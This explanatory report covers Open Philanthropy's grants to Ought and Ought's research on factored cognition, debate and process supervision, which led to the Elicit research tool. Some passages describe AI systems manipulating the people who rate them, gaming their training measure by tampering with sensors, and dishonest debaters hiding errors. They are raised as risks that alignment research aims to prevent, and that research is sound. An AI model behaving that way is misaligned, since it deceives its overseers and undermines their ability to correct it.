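# Open Philanthropy's funding of Ought in 2020–2021 and the path to Elicit

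## What Ought was testing before the 2020 grant

Ought was a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco that studied how machine learning could help people think through hard, open-ended questions. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had earned a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and then done postdoctoral research at Stanford, according to Ought's team page. Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant that now belongs to a separate company.

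Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, gave Ought general support grants, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018), it called Ought's research important and neglected as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. By January 2020, the month of the last grant on record, Ought had spent more than a year on experiments in which people, rather than machines, did almost all the reasoning.

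### Work too complex to check

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring its output, so they need a way to tell good output from bad. In Go the rules supply the score, and for photograph labelling a person can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where neither works, such as designing a city's transit system. No single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a design, and the results take years to appear. Developers can use an easier measure instead, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but a system trained hard enough to raise those ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

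In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller described the same difficulty as a problem of delegation. Suppose someone who wears glasses asks experts whether to have laser eye surgery, and the experts care only about the score she gives their answers. One tells her that the risks outweigh the benefits, and another that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. Both answers sound fine, and she lacks the knowledge to follow the experts' full reasoning. She can, however, judge answers to smaller questions, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss or which the latest clinical trial mentions, by looking at the posts or the trial and picking the better summary. Once she has good answers to those, she can move on to the harder question of whether to choose surgery or glasses, given how they compare on these factors.

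Ought called this kind of splitting factored cognition. Each part goes to someone who sees little of the whole. That restriction makes the work harder, but it is necessary because a method that required every helper to understand the entire problem could not handle problems too big for one person.

Two proposals for training AI systems depend on some version of the idea. The first is amplification, which Christiano and his co-authors described as a loop between a human, H, and a model, X. H breaks a question into subquestions, has copies of X answer them and combines the results. X then learns to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together. At first X is no help, so it learns only the easy answers that H can give alone. H and the copies of X can then answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and so on. Christiano and colleagues made the loop work on five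 algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. But they used a hand-written program in place of the human, and they acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, which Ought's experiments set out to test.

The second proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In one example, the systems are asked where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge follows only this line of argument, not the full tree of possible arguments. The method therefore depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as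 a question for experiment. Researchers are still testing this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%, while weaker language models acting as judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

Splitting a task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists as an open question whether this is true of alignment research, where some of the parts will be judgment calls on which experts disagree. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also leaves open which tasks people can usefully split.

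### Producing answers in pieces

By mid-2018 Ought had built Mosaic, a web app in which users answer a question by opening subquestions beneath it. Ought had tried the app only informally, with one user at a time. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) records about 100 participant-hours of proper trials by the end of that year, half in Mosaic and half in a simpler app, Relay.

The Mosaic half had seven one-hour online sessions. Ought brought in seven to ten people for each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety nonprofit) and similar places. The sessions totaled about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy. In all but one session, participants worked on SAT reading-comprehension questions. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer its question or break it down further.

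This was slow. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so sessions ended with only a few problems solved. Time limits also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. To save time, it added "oracles", participants with full background knowledge who answered the routine subquestions directly and left the doubtful ones to the other participants.

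In Relay, participants worked in sequence on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. This result shows little, because some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Ought regarded all of this as practice in running such experiments, and said only that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

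### Judging answers instead

In March 2019 Ought switched participants from building answers out of parts to judging which of two finished answers was better, using the same splitting method. Ought called this factored evaluation. In a simplified example, the old task was to list the nouns in a sentence, and the new task was to say whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to that request.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. If an expert or a trained model can already answer well, people only need to check the answer, not rebuild it from small pieces, and checking is often easier, as with a finished Sudoku. Producing answers in pieces had also required enormous trees of subquestions for any task of interest. Finally, a model can be trained to imitate a record of people producing answers, but if it cannot imitate them exactly, the record does not show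 which of its imperfect attempts is better, whereas a choice between two answers does.

The new experiments ran as a game. For example, the judge had to decide what a critic at the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible false one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts again gave one honest and one dishonest answer to each question, and a new judge had to tell them apart under the same rules. The chain ended when a judge could choose without asking another question. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not falsify quotations from the text.

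Stuhlmüller's talk included a worked example about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. One expert answered that the plan had fundamental flaws, the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The argument moved to whether the presenters of the television programme *MythBusters*, who had built a small boat from the material, thought the idea would work at full size. A quotation showing that they doubted anyone could build a carrier was enough for a judge who knew nothing about Habakkuk to see which reply was right.

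By October 2019 more than 60 participants were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. People playing to win mostly developed tactics that suited the rules of this game and the habits of music reviewers, rather than the good lines of questioning the staff had expected. Careful participants still made slips, and a slip could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought began looking at giving each subtask to several people and letting them vote. The trees had also become unwieldy again. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without reaching an answer.

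Machines could not yet do the participants' work. Ought built a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that split compound trivia questions into parts and searched Google for each part. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought therefore kept using human participants but simplified the task. Its own staff would design the strategies, and the tests would begin with single-layer trees.

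### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published the most careful of these tests on 11 January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues. An expert wrote out a complete argument in advance, and judges checked it in fragments, without the live questioning used earlier.

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a "root claim" about it that the expert was at least 90% confident was true or false. These verdicts served as the correct answers. The expert then built a tree of supporting claims and quotes under the root claim, and a second expert who had also read the review chose quotes to rebut it. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim,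 and each subclaim had its own supporting quotes, again with rebuttals.

Judges saw only part of a depth-2 tree at a time, whereas a judge in debate usually sees the entire exchange. Some rated how likely a subclaim was given its quotes, and others rated how likely the root claim was if its subclaims were true. At least four people rated every step, and Ought combined their ratings by taking a chosen percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if this number cleared a threshold, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough ratings, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, for a total of 2,722 judgments.

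One false claim, in Ought's simplified version, was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement travel the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

- the reviewer emphasises the film's political reading of Chinese history
- the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban

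That made five steps to rate, four from quotes to subclaims and one from the subclaims to the root claim. The fifth step was flawed. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people, but nothing in the four subclaims connects that pleasure to the politics. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no line in the review states what the argument lacks. The judges missed it too, so every step passed and the false root claim was accepted as true.

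Ought measured the method's precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). Ought cared most about precision, since accepting a false claim is a worse mistake than rejecting a true one.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
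| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. The depth-0 column shows roughly how much this fitting can improve the results by itself. Those judges had no evidence and were right on only 20 of 51 claims when they had to pick true or false, yet the fitted settings give them perfect precision and accuracy above 50%. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 added only one accepted true claim and removed one accepted false claim, and Ought did not claim that the two depths differ.

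Other settings gave worse results. With the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall rose to 0.50. With the median and a 75% threshold, precision was 0.60, recall 0.25 and accuracy 0.55. Rejecting every claim unread would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The results were poor because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims even when they were false. The best depth-2 setting used the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judges per step is in effect the rating of the most sceptical judge. The ratings still carried some information, since by the 25th-percentile measure nine of the trees for false claims contained a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims.

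Ought manually reviewed the mistakes at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold, counting nine false claims accepted (though a precision of 0.60 fits eight better) and twelve true claims rejected. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated, as with the banned film. Short quotes also caused problems. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across his review and would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

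The rejected true claims often had the opposite problem. A critic can show over two paragraphs of description that a film is avant-garde without writing a sentence that an expert could quote as evidence. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight.

Ought had proposed several fixes but not yet tried them: rebuttals in the expert's own words, simpler steps, larger trees and better checks on the root claims. These might not have been enough, because free-form rebuttals help only when the honest side can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human judges and found, in *Debate update*, that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

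Ought concluded that factored evaluation could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method in its current form was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It acknowledged several weaknesses in the design. The same expert wrote each claim and its tree, and was told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support well. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Some participants rated several steps of one tree, which may have given them information they shouldn't have had, although Ought asked about this and discarded the ratings of those who said it had. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to go on than depth-1 judges, yet they did hardly any better.

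Factored cognition is worth the overhead only if deeper trees can settle questions that shallower ones cannot, and Ought could not show this with these 49 trees. The staff hoped to reach trees of depth 5 and claims about whole collections of books. In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller had hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within a year or so, but these results fell short of that. Evans shared them on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments that Ought had talked about.

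## How the January 2020 grant was set and what it paid for

Open Philanthropy made three general support grants to Ought, totaling $3,118,333: $525,000 in May 2018, $1,000,000 in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020. It published a fairly full explanation of its reasons for the first grant, but very little about its reasons for the other two.

### The 2018 case and Paul Christiano's roles

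Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, investigated the first grant. Open Philanthropy considered the research important and neglected, and it cited the enthusiasm of Paul Christiano, whose judgment it trusted. It also thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change his plans in response. It saw "some minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as its link with the Stanford researcher Noah Goodman, a place in a start-up accelerator, and the prototypes and talks Stuhlmüller had already produced.

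The money was mainly for hiring. Ought planned to add as many as four people by 2020, probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. Open Philanthropy expected its grant and a separate one from Christiano to support Ought for one to three years, depending on how fast Ought hired. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers and said it would treat any as a bonus. Dewey planned to check on progress once a year by phoning Stuhlmüller and reading what Ought had published.

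Open Philanthropy also said it might give more if Ought wanted to hire further while keeping reasonable reserves, or if, after two to two and a half years, Ought wanted to keep a team of four going. Dewey would lean strongly towards more money in either case, provided that Ought's research progress looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Other measures of success mattered less, and Ought did not have to reach any particular result.

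The second grant came after only eighteen months, which fits the first case better than the second. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* gives the term as two years and says that Ought's research was relevant to AI alignment, but does not mention the renewal test. An adviser could have been impressed by how carefully Ought ran and reported its experiments, but a month before the grant Ought had said that it could not yet show the main result, that factored evaluation worked reliably.

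Christiano was one of the technical advisers whose opinion counted in that test. He had also helped write the amplification and debate proposals that motivated Ought's experiments. He donated to Ought and sat on its board. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a collection of Ought's tax returns, lists him as an unpaid board member in every return from the year ending February 2018 to the year ending February 2024, so he held the seat before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. Open Philanthropy's 2018 write-up disclosed that Christiano was its adviser and a fellow donor, but did not mention the board seat. Ought's website did name him as a board member and collaborator.

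Christiano's support was weaker evidence than the same opinion from an equally expert outsider would have been, because a board member is supposed to want the organisation to succeed and a researcher naturally wants to see his own ideas tested. There is still a reasonable case for relying on him, since few people understood this research as well as he did, and he was spending his own money on it, not earning any from it. According to an undated summary, which may have been written after these grants, Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy requires grant investigators to disclose close relationships. Depending on the conflict, they may also have to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. The summary does not mention outside advisers. Open Philanthropy did not say what part, if any, Christiano played in the 2019 and 2020 decisions.

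### How the committee set the amount

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* is two short paragraphs long. In the first, Open Philanthropy gives the amount and says that factored cognition is relevant to AI alignment. In the second, it says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The write-up doesn't include a budget, hiring plan, time period or questions for follow-up, and it doesn't discuss the film-review experiment, which Ought published the same month.

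The 2019 entry contains no pros and cons, so the reference to past write-ups leads back to May 2018. The 2018 write-up has a section on the case for the grant but none on the case against it. The public reasoning for the largest grant therefore dates from before Ought had run its main experiments. Open Philanthropy also used almost the same sentence about pros and cons for two grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good.

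The committee, called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations. Open Philanthropy's page *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, describes the procedure as an experiment for some of its largest effective altruism grantees. Members read material the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to set the grant amounts.

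The following example is invented. Three members have $10 million to divide between two organisations:

| Invented votes, in $ million | Organisation A | Organisation B | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second member | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Third member | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average, which becomes the result | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Organisation B receives $3 million even though the third member would have given it nothing. If the committee had needed everyone's agreement, that member could have blocked the grant. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to leave room for individual judgment and keep what it calls hits-based giving, accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously.

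An amount set this way is hard to interpret because it depends on the budget and the other organisations competing for it, as well as on the recipient's merits. The $1,593,333 is therefore not an estimate of what a particular plan at Ought would cost. Averaging may also explain why the figure isn't round, even if the individual votes were, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the votes. Its page about the committee does not name the members either, so it does not show whether Christiano was one of them.

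Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for trying the committee. As these organisations grew, it had found it hard to decide how large each grant should be. It also felt it did not understand their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to oversee them, given how much of their funding it supplied. It hoped that involving more people in the decisions would make them less dependent on one person's views and make each organisation accountable to more people.

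Open Philanthropy wrote that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations of these organisations had been deeper than they were. This is a reason not to treat the size of the 2020 grant as a sign that Open Philanthropy had studied Ought's results closely. The committee may have discussed those results at length, but there is no public account of any such discussion. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two of its grantmaking teams.

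### The missing $260,000

Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the January 2020 grant as $1,333,333, $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The difference comes from a planned partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, announced the partnership in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019). Delo would provide about $5 million a year at first, and Open Philanthropy would choose grants aimed at protecting the long-term future. When Ought announced its new funding in February 2020, it said the partnership had made $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's support possible.

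In October 2020, US authorities charged BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo (Wise, *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*, 2020). Open Philanthropy then dropped the plan. It said in an update to the original announcement it had never received any money from Delo. It had told a few grantees to expect part of their funding through the partnership, but all of it came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

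The same thing happened to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced a grant of $7,703,750 in 2020 and attributed $1.46 million of it to the partnership. MIRI later added that other funders had supplied that portion and that the size of the grant had not changed. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, again the full amount minus Delo's expected share.

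The full $1,593,333 is therefore the right figure for Ought's grant. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* still listed the lower amount in October 2025, and Open Philanthropy still listed the higher one a month later. Good Ventures may never have updated its entry, or Moskovitz and Tuna may have paid the $260,000 through a different body. Coefficient Giving says that it generally recommends grants instead of paying them itself, and that Good Ventures is one of several organisations that may provide the money.

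### The February 2020 round and Ought's accounts

Ought announced the grant as part of a $3.8 million funding round that also included the November 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy's two grants totaled $2,593,333, about 69% of the round. Christiano gave $900,000 and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future, gave $100,000. Smaller donors together gave $40,559.

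Open Philanthropy and its technical adviser thus supplied about 92% of the round. The other donors gave too little to be much of an independent check on Open Philanthropy's view of Ought.

In the announcement, Ought called itself an "unusual research-product hybrid organization" and said its donors accepted this. It wanted to help people answer questions such as whether to buy a house or how many staff to hire, by having machines do parts of the reasoning. Ought did not say how it would divide the money between research and product development, and general support did not require it to.

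Ought's Form 990s, the yearly public tax returns of US nonprofits, show how much it spent. Its financial year ended in February, so the first row below covers the year when it announced the round.

| Year ending | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |
| February 2021 | $1,778,546 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 |
| February 2022 | $796,178 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 |

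Revenue for the year ending February 2020 was almost six times the previous year's $809,500. The new grants probably explain most of the increase, but the summary figures do not break revenue down by donor or show when Ought recorded the two-year grant. US nonprofits usually record an unconditional pledge in the year they receive it, even if some of the cash comes later. If Ought did this, the whole $1,000,000 belongs in the first row.

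Ought spent about $2.73 million in the two years after the round. The January 2020 grant equaled roughly 58% of that, but this comparison only gives a sense of scale. Ought had several donors and Open Philanthropy's money was for general support, so these returns can't show which grant paid for which project.

Salaries and wages made up about 60% of Ought's spending in both years, rising from $708,442 to $940,699. In the second year Ought paid Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, its chief operating officer, about $150,000 each. The returns list two other employees that year, Ben Rachbach and Eli Lifland, both as experimenters.

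Over these two years, Ought took in about $2.57 million, nearly as much as it spent, and its net assets fell by only about $68,000. In February 2022 it had enough money for almost two and a half years at its latest rate of spending.

### No grant listed for 2021

As of September 2025, Open Philanthropy's records listed only three grants to Ought, awarded in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The two-year grant from November 2019 ran into 2021, but the records list no grant awarded that year. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, put Open Philanthropy's total support for Ought at over $3.1 million as of July 2022. That matches the three grants, although the figure may come from the same records.

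An unlisted grant is possible but unlikely. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that its databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants. It omits some in rare cases where publishing them could endanger the recipients or make their work much less effective. Neither reason obviously applies to Ought, whose earlier grants were public.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a $542,000 grant from Tallinn to Ought for general support in the second half of 2021. Six recommenders each estimated how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant, and the funders decided how much weight to give each recommender. The system favoured applicants that at least one recommender was excited about, even if the others were not. The fund warned that some of the listed grants might fall through for practical reasons.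 If Ought received this one and counted it in the year ending February 2022, it made up about 71% of that year's $766,287 in contributions.

Open Philanthropy did not publicly explain why it made no new grant to Ought in 2021, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest is that Ought did not need the money. It began its financial year in March 2021 with $4.4 million, nearly four times its spending the previous year, and the term of the two-year grant had not ended. But the accounts would look the same if Open Philanthropy had become less confident in Ought, or if it had turned down an application.

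## From experiments with people to the Elicit tool, 2020–2022

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, so the film-review study it published in January 2020 described finished work. Ought's *Updates* page lists no later trial with human judges. Open Philanthropy had not tied its money to the experiments, so Ought could try something else.

Ought partly explained the change in a question session on the EA Forum in August 2022. Choosing the right task for an experiment had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. When a trial failed, the staff often could not tell whether they had picked a bad task or whether splitting did not work. The findings also seemed unlikely to hold up in real use, whereas a product would at least show them which tasks mattered to people. These were sensible reasons to stop, but Ought moved on before finding out whether deeper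 trees could settle harder questions.

### A tool for forecasters

Ought announced the first version of Elicit in October 2020 as a tool for judgmental forecasting, in which forecasters rely on their own beliefs about the world because they have too little data for a statistical model. They might use it to predict an election or a competitor's plans.

Ought's *Introducing Elicit*, written for users of the prediction website Metaculus, used the example of forecasting the share of US adults who would get a flu vaccine in the 2020–2021 season. A forecaster entered ranges and the probability she gave to each. Elicit fitted a curve to these numbers and showed what else the curve implied. If an implied probability looked wrong, she changed her entries. The ranges could overlap, and their probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. She could also attach notes, split the question into smaller ones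 and keep old versions of her forecast. Once the answer was known, she could see whether she had missed a consideration or given one too much weight.

At this stage Elicit did the arithmetic for reasoning that people supplied. Ought planned to gradually shift work from people to language models, which would suggest subquestions and look up how often similar events had happened. Eventually the models would propose a complete breakdown of the question for the forecaster to accept or reject.

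Forecasting appealed to Ought partly because many decisions depend on it. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising needs to estimate its revenue with and without the adverts. Ought cited Open Philanthropy as an example of an organisation that needs forecasts about the distant future.

Forecasting was also hard for machine learning. A model trained to imitate human forecasters probably won't become much better than they are. Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, can surpass them, but it needs quick feedback, and a forecast about 2030 can't be scored for years. Ought therefore expected that beating human forecasters would also require something like factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate. Ought called forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally".

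### From forecasts to literature reviews

Elicit's research features began as an aid to forecasters. In December 2020, Ought's jungofthewon posted *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, inviting LessWrong readers to try "actions" built on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. Users could create an action by giving a few examples, without writing code. Existing actions found datasets and think-tank publications or broke a vague query into subquestions.

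Ought also dropped Ergo, its open-source Python library for combining model forecasts with human judgments. It had concluded that for many questions, forecasters lacked the research and reasoning behind a good forecast more than they lacked software. In 2021 it turned Elicit into a tool for that earlier stage of forecasting.

That year Ought also measured how well language models could do the kind of sorting that researchers give to assistants. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland et al., 2021) collected 11 classification tasks that someone actually wanted done. One was to decide which papers belonged in a review of ways to increase charitable donations, and another was to sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories. Each task came with written instructions and 50 labelled examples, about as many as Elicit's users were willing to label.

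The team scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall, and gave rare categories the same weight as common ones. Crowdsourced workers without special expertise averaged 0.735 and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. GPT-3 did especially badly on the bank queries, with 0.299 against the workers' 0.607. But it beat them on three tasks, two of which involved screening research papers. Neither GPT-3 nor the workers did well on those two, where every score was between 0.46 and 0.66.

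The human lead lasted about eight months. In May 2022, Liu, Tam and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* that a model they had trained further on each task's examples scored 75.8%, against 73.5% for the workers. This is little evidence of how the model would compare with experts, since the workers were not experts and struggled most on tasks that needed specialist knowledge.

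By then Elicit could search for papers on a research question, summarise what was relevant in each abstract and answer further questions about the papers. A literature review combined about ten such subtasks. GPT-3 sometimes made things up in its one-sentence summaries, even though it was given the whole abstract and could have copied the best sentence. Training it on examples made the summaries more relevant but at first made the fabrications worse. In *The Plan for Elicit*, published in April 2022, Ought said that better training data had since reduced them. In the comments, it put the misrepresentation rate at about 10% and called it unacceptable.

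Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users when Ought published the plan. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried it and about 10,000 were using it each month. Users told Ought that it saved them one or two hours a week. Growth by word of mouth suggests that researchers found Elicit useful, but Ought had not yet tested whether it improved their conclusions. Ought said it would probably run a formal evaluation, such as a randomised trial, at some point.

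### Splitting questions inside Elicit

Factored cognition survived in the way Ought wanted Elicit to answer questions. In the August 2022 session it gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?", meaning one in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question splits like this:

- Were participants kept from knowing which treatment they got?
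  - Did the trial use a placebo?
    - Which parts of the paper discuss one?
      - Does this particular paragraph say that there was one?
  - Did participants know whether they were getting it?
- Were the researchers kept from knowing too?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level with the most relevant phrases. A person can check that answer in seconds without reading the rest of the study. In its earlier experiments, Ought had paid people to answer these small questions. Now language models could answer them, and people could concentrate on deciding how to divide the task and checking the results.

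### The case for supervising process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) explains why Ought wanted to build AI systems this way. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting a whole system until its final results score well, or supervise process, judging each step by whether it is the right thing to do. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

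The argument starts with tasks whose results come too late to learn from. A developer can find out within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but not how a policy will turn out in thirty years. If AI improves only where feedback is fast, it may become very good at persuasion but stay poor at long-term planning. Supervising the steps would let developers train systems to plan without waiting decades for results.

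Ought also raised the familiar danger that a system will game the measure it is trained on, in extreme cases by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought wanted people to understand each component's role and judge the component on that role alone, so that the system would have no overall score to game.

Ought also thought developers would find it hard to go back once they had chosen outcome-based systems. They can nearly always improve a system on a given measure by training its parts together, but the parts then stop doing separate jobs that people can understand. Ought imagined a process-based system that could protect itself, in which one component would reject any change that made another component's role less clear. It admitted that this protection would work in fewer circumstances than the pull towards outcome-based systems. The owners would also have to keep the protective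 component even when removing it would improve results.

The history was also discouraging. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems, then replaced them with systems trained end to end, which worked much better. Ought concluded that researchers needed to develop process-based methods early, so that developers would have something good enough to switch to if outcome-trained systems later caused serious trouble.

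All of this depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. This is factored cognition, which the experiments with people had not shown to work on hard problems.

### Testing the method on research papers

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tried the approach on questions that Elicit's users ask about papers. A developer starts with a simple breakdown and runs it on papers for which people have already written correct answers. The developer then finds the steps that failed, improves them, perhaps by splitting them further or adding examples, and runs the test again. Ought built an open-source program, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), that displays the input and output of each model call.

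Elicit's existing method was the starting point. One model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from the top-ranked paragraph. The table gives accuracy on papers set aside for testing. The first five tasks concern randomised medical and social-science trials, and the last uses questions about language-processing papers.

| Task | Test items | Elicit's existing method | Refined breakdown |
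|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants followed the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the last four tasks, about half or more of the gain came from finding the right text. In the treatment task, the existing method wrongly reported 51 times that a paper did not mention the answer. In all 51 cases, the one paragraph it had selected did not contain the answer.

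The new method paired every paragraph with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" and calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence. The score was exp((1/t) Σ log pᵢ), where t is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sentence and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the text before it. A low score meant the paragraph probably contained an answer. The model then answered from several promising paragraphs instead of one. The rest of the gain came from showing it examples of good answers written by experts.

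The 98% placebo result is less impressive than it sounds. Ought's breakdown used two methods. One followed the way its staff read a trial, by listing the groups of participants and asking whether any received a placebo. The other answered the question separately for each paragraph and combined the answers. Almost all the improvement came from the second method. A plain keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" also reached 94%. The keyword search was much worse at describing the placebo, but that test had only 20 papers, of which it got 2 right and the breakdown got 13.

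The results on the language-processing papers are the better evidence that the method generalises. The team had refined its approach on medical and social-science trials, and the version that worked best on those trials also worked best on the papers.

However, the developers always had the correct answers, so the study could not test process supervision on questions where nobody can check the outcome. Ought wanted process supervision mainly for such questions. Most of the benefit came from helping a model handle long papers, which better models might do without help. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better infrastructure, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

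### Objections and Ought's replies

A questioner in the August 2022 session agreed that training a whole system on outcomes was dangerous but worried that the parts could be misaligned too. Ought replied that smaller models would be less able to hide a scheme and easier for researchers to understand, and that narrow tasks would be easier to specify and to test for bad behaviour. It expected to rely less on end-to-end training, but not to avoid it entirely. This is a reasonable case for future systems, but it did not describe Elicit very well. Many of the steps in *Iterated Decomposition* were calls to text-davinci-002, a general-purpose model whose inner workings Ought did not understand or control.

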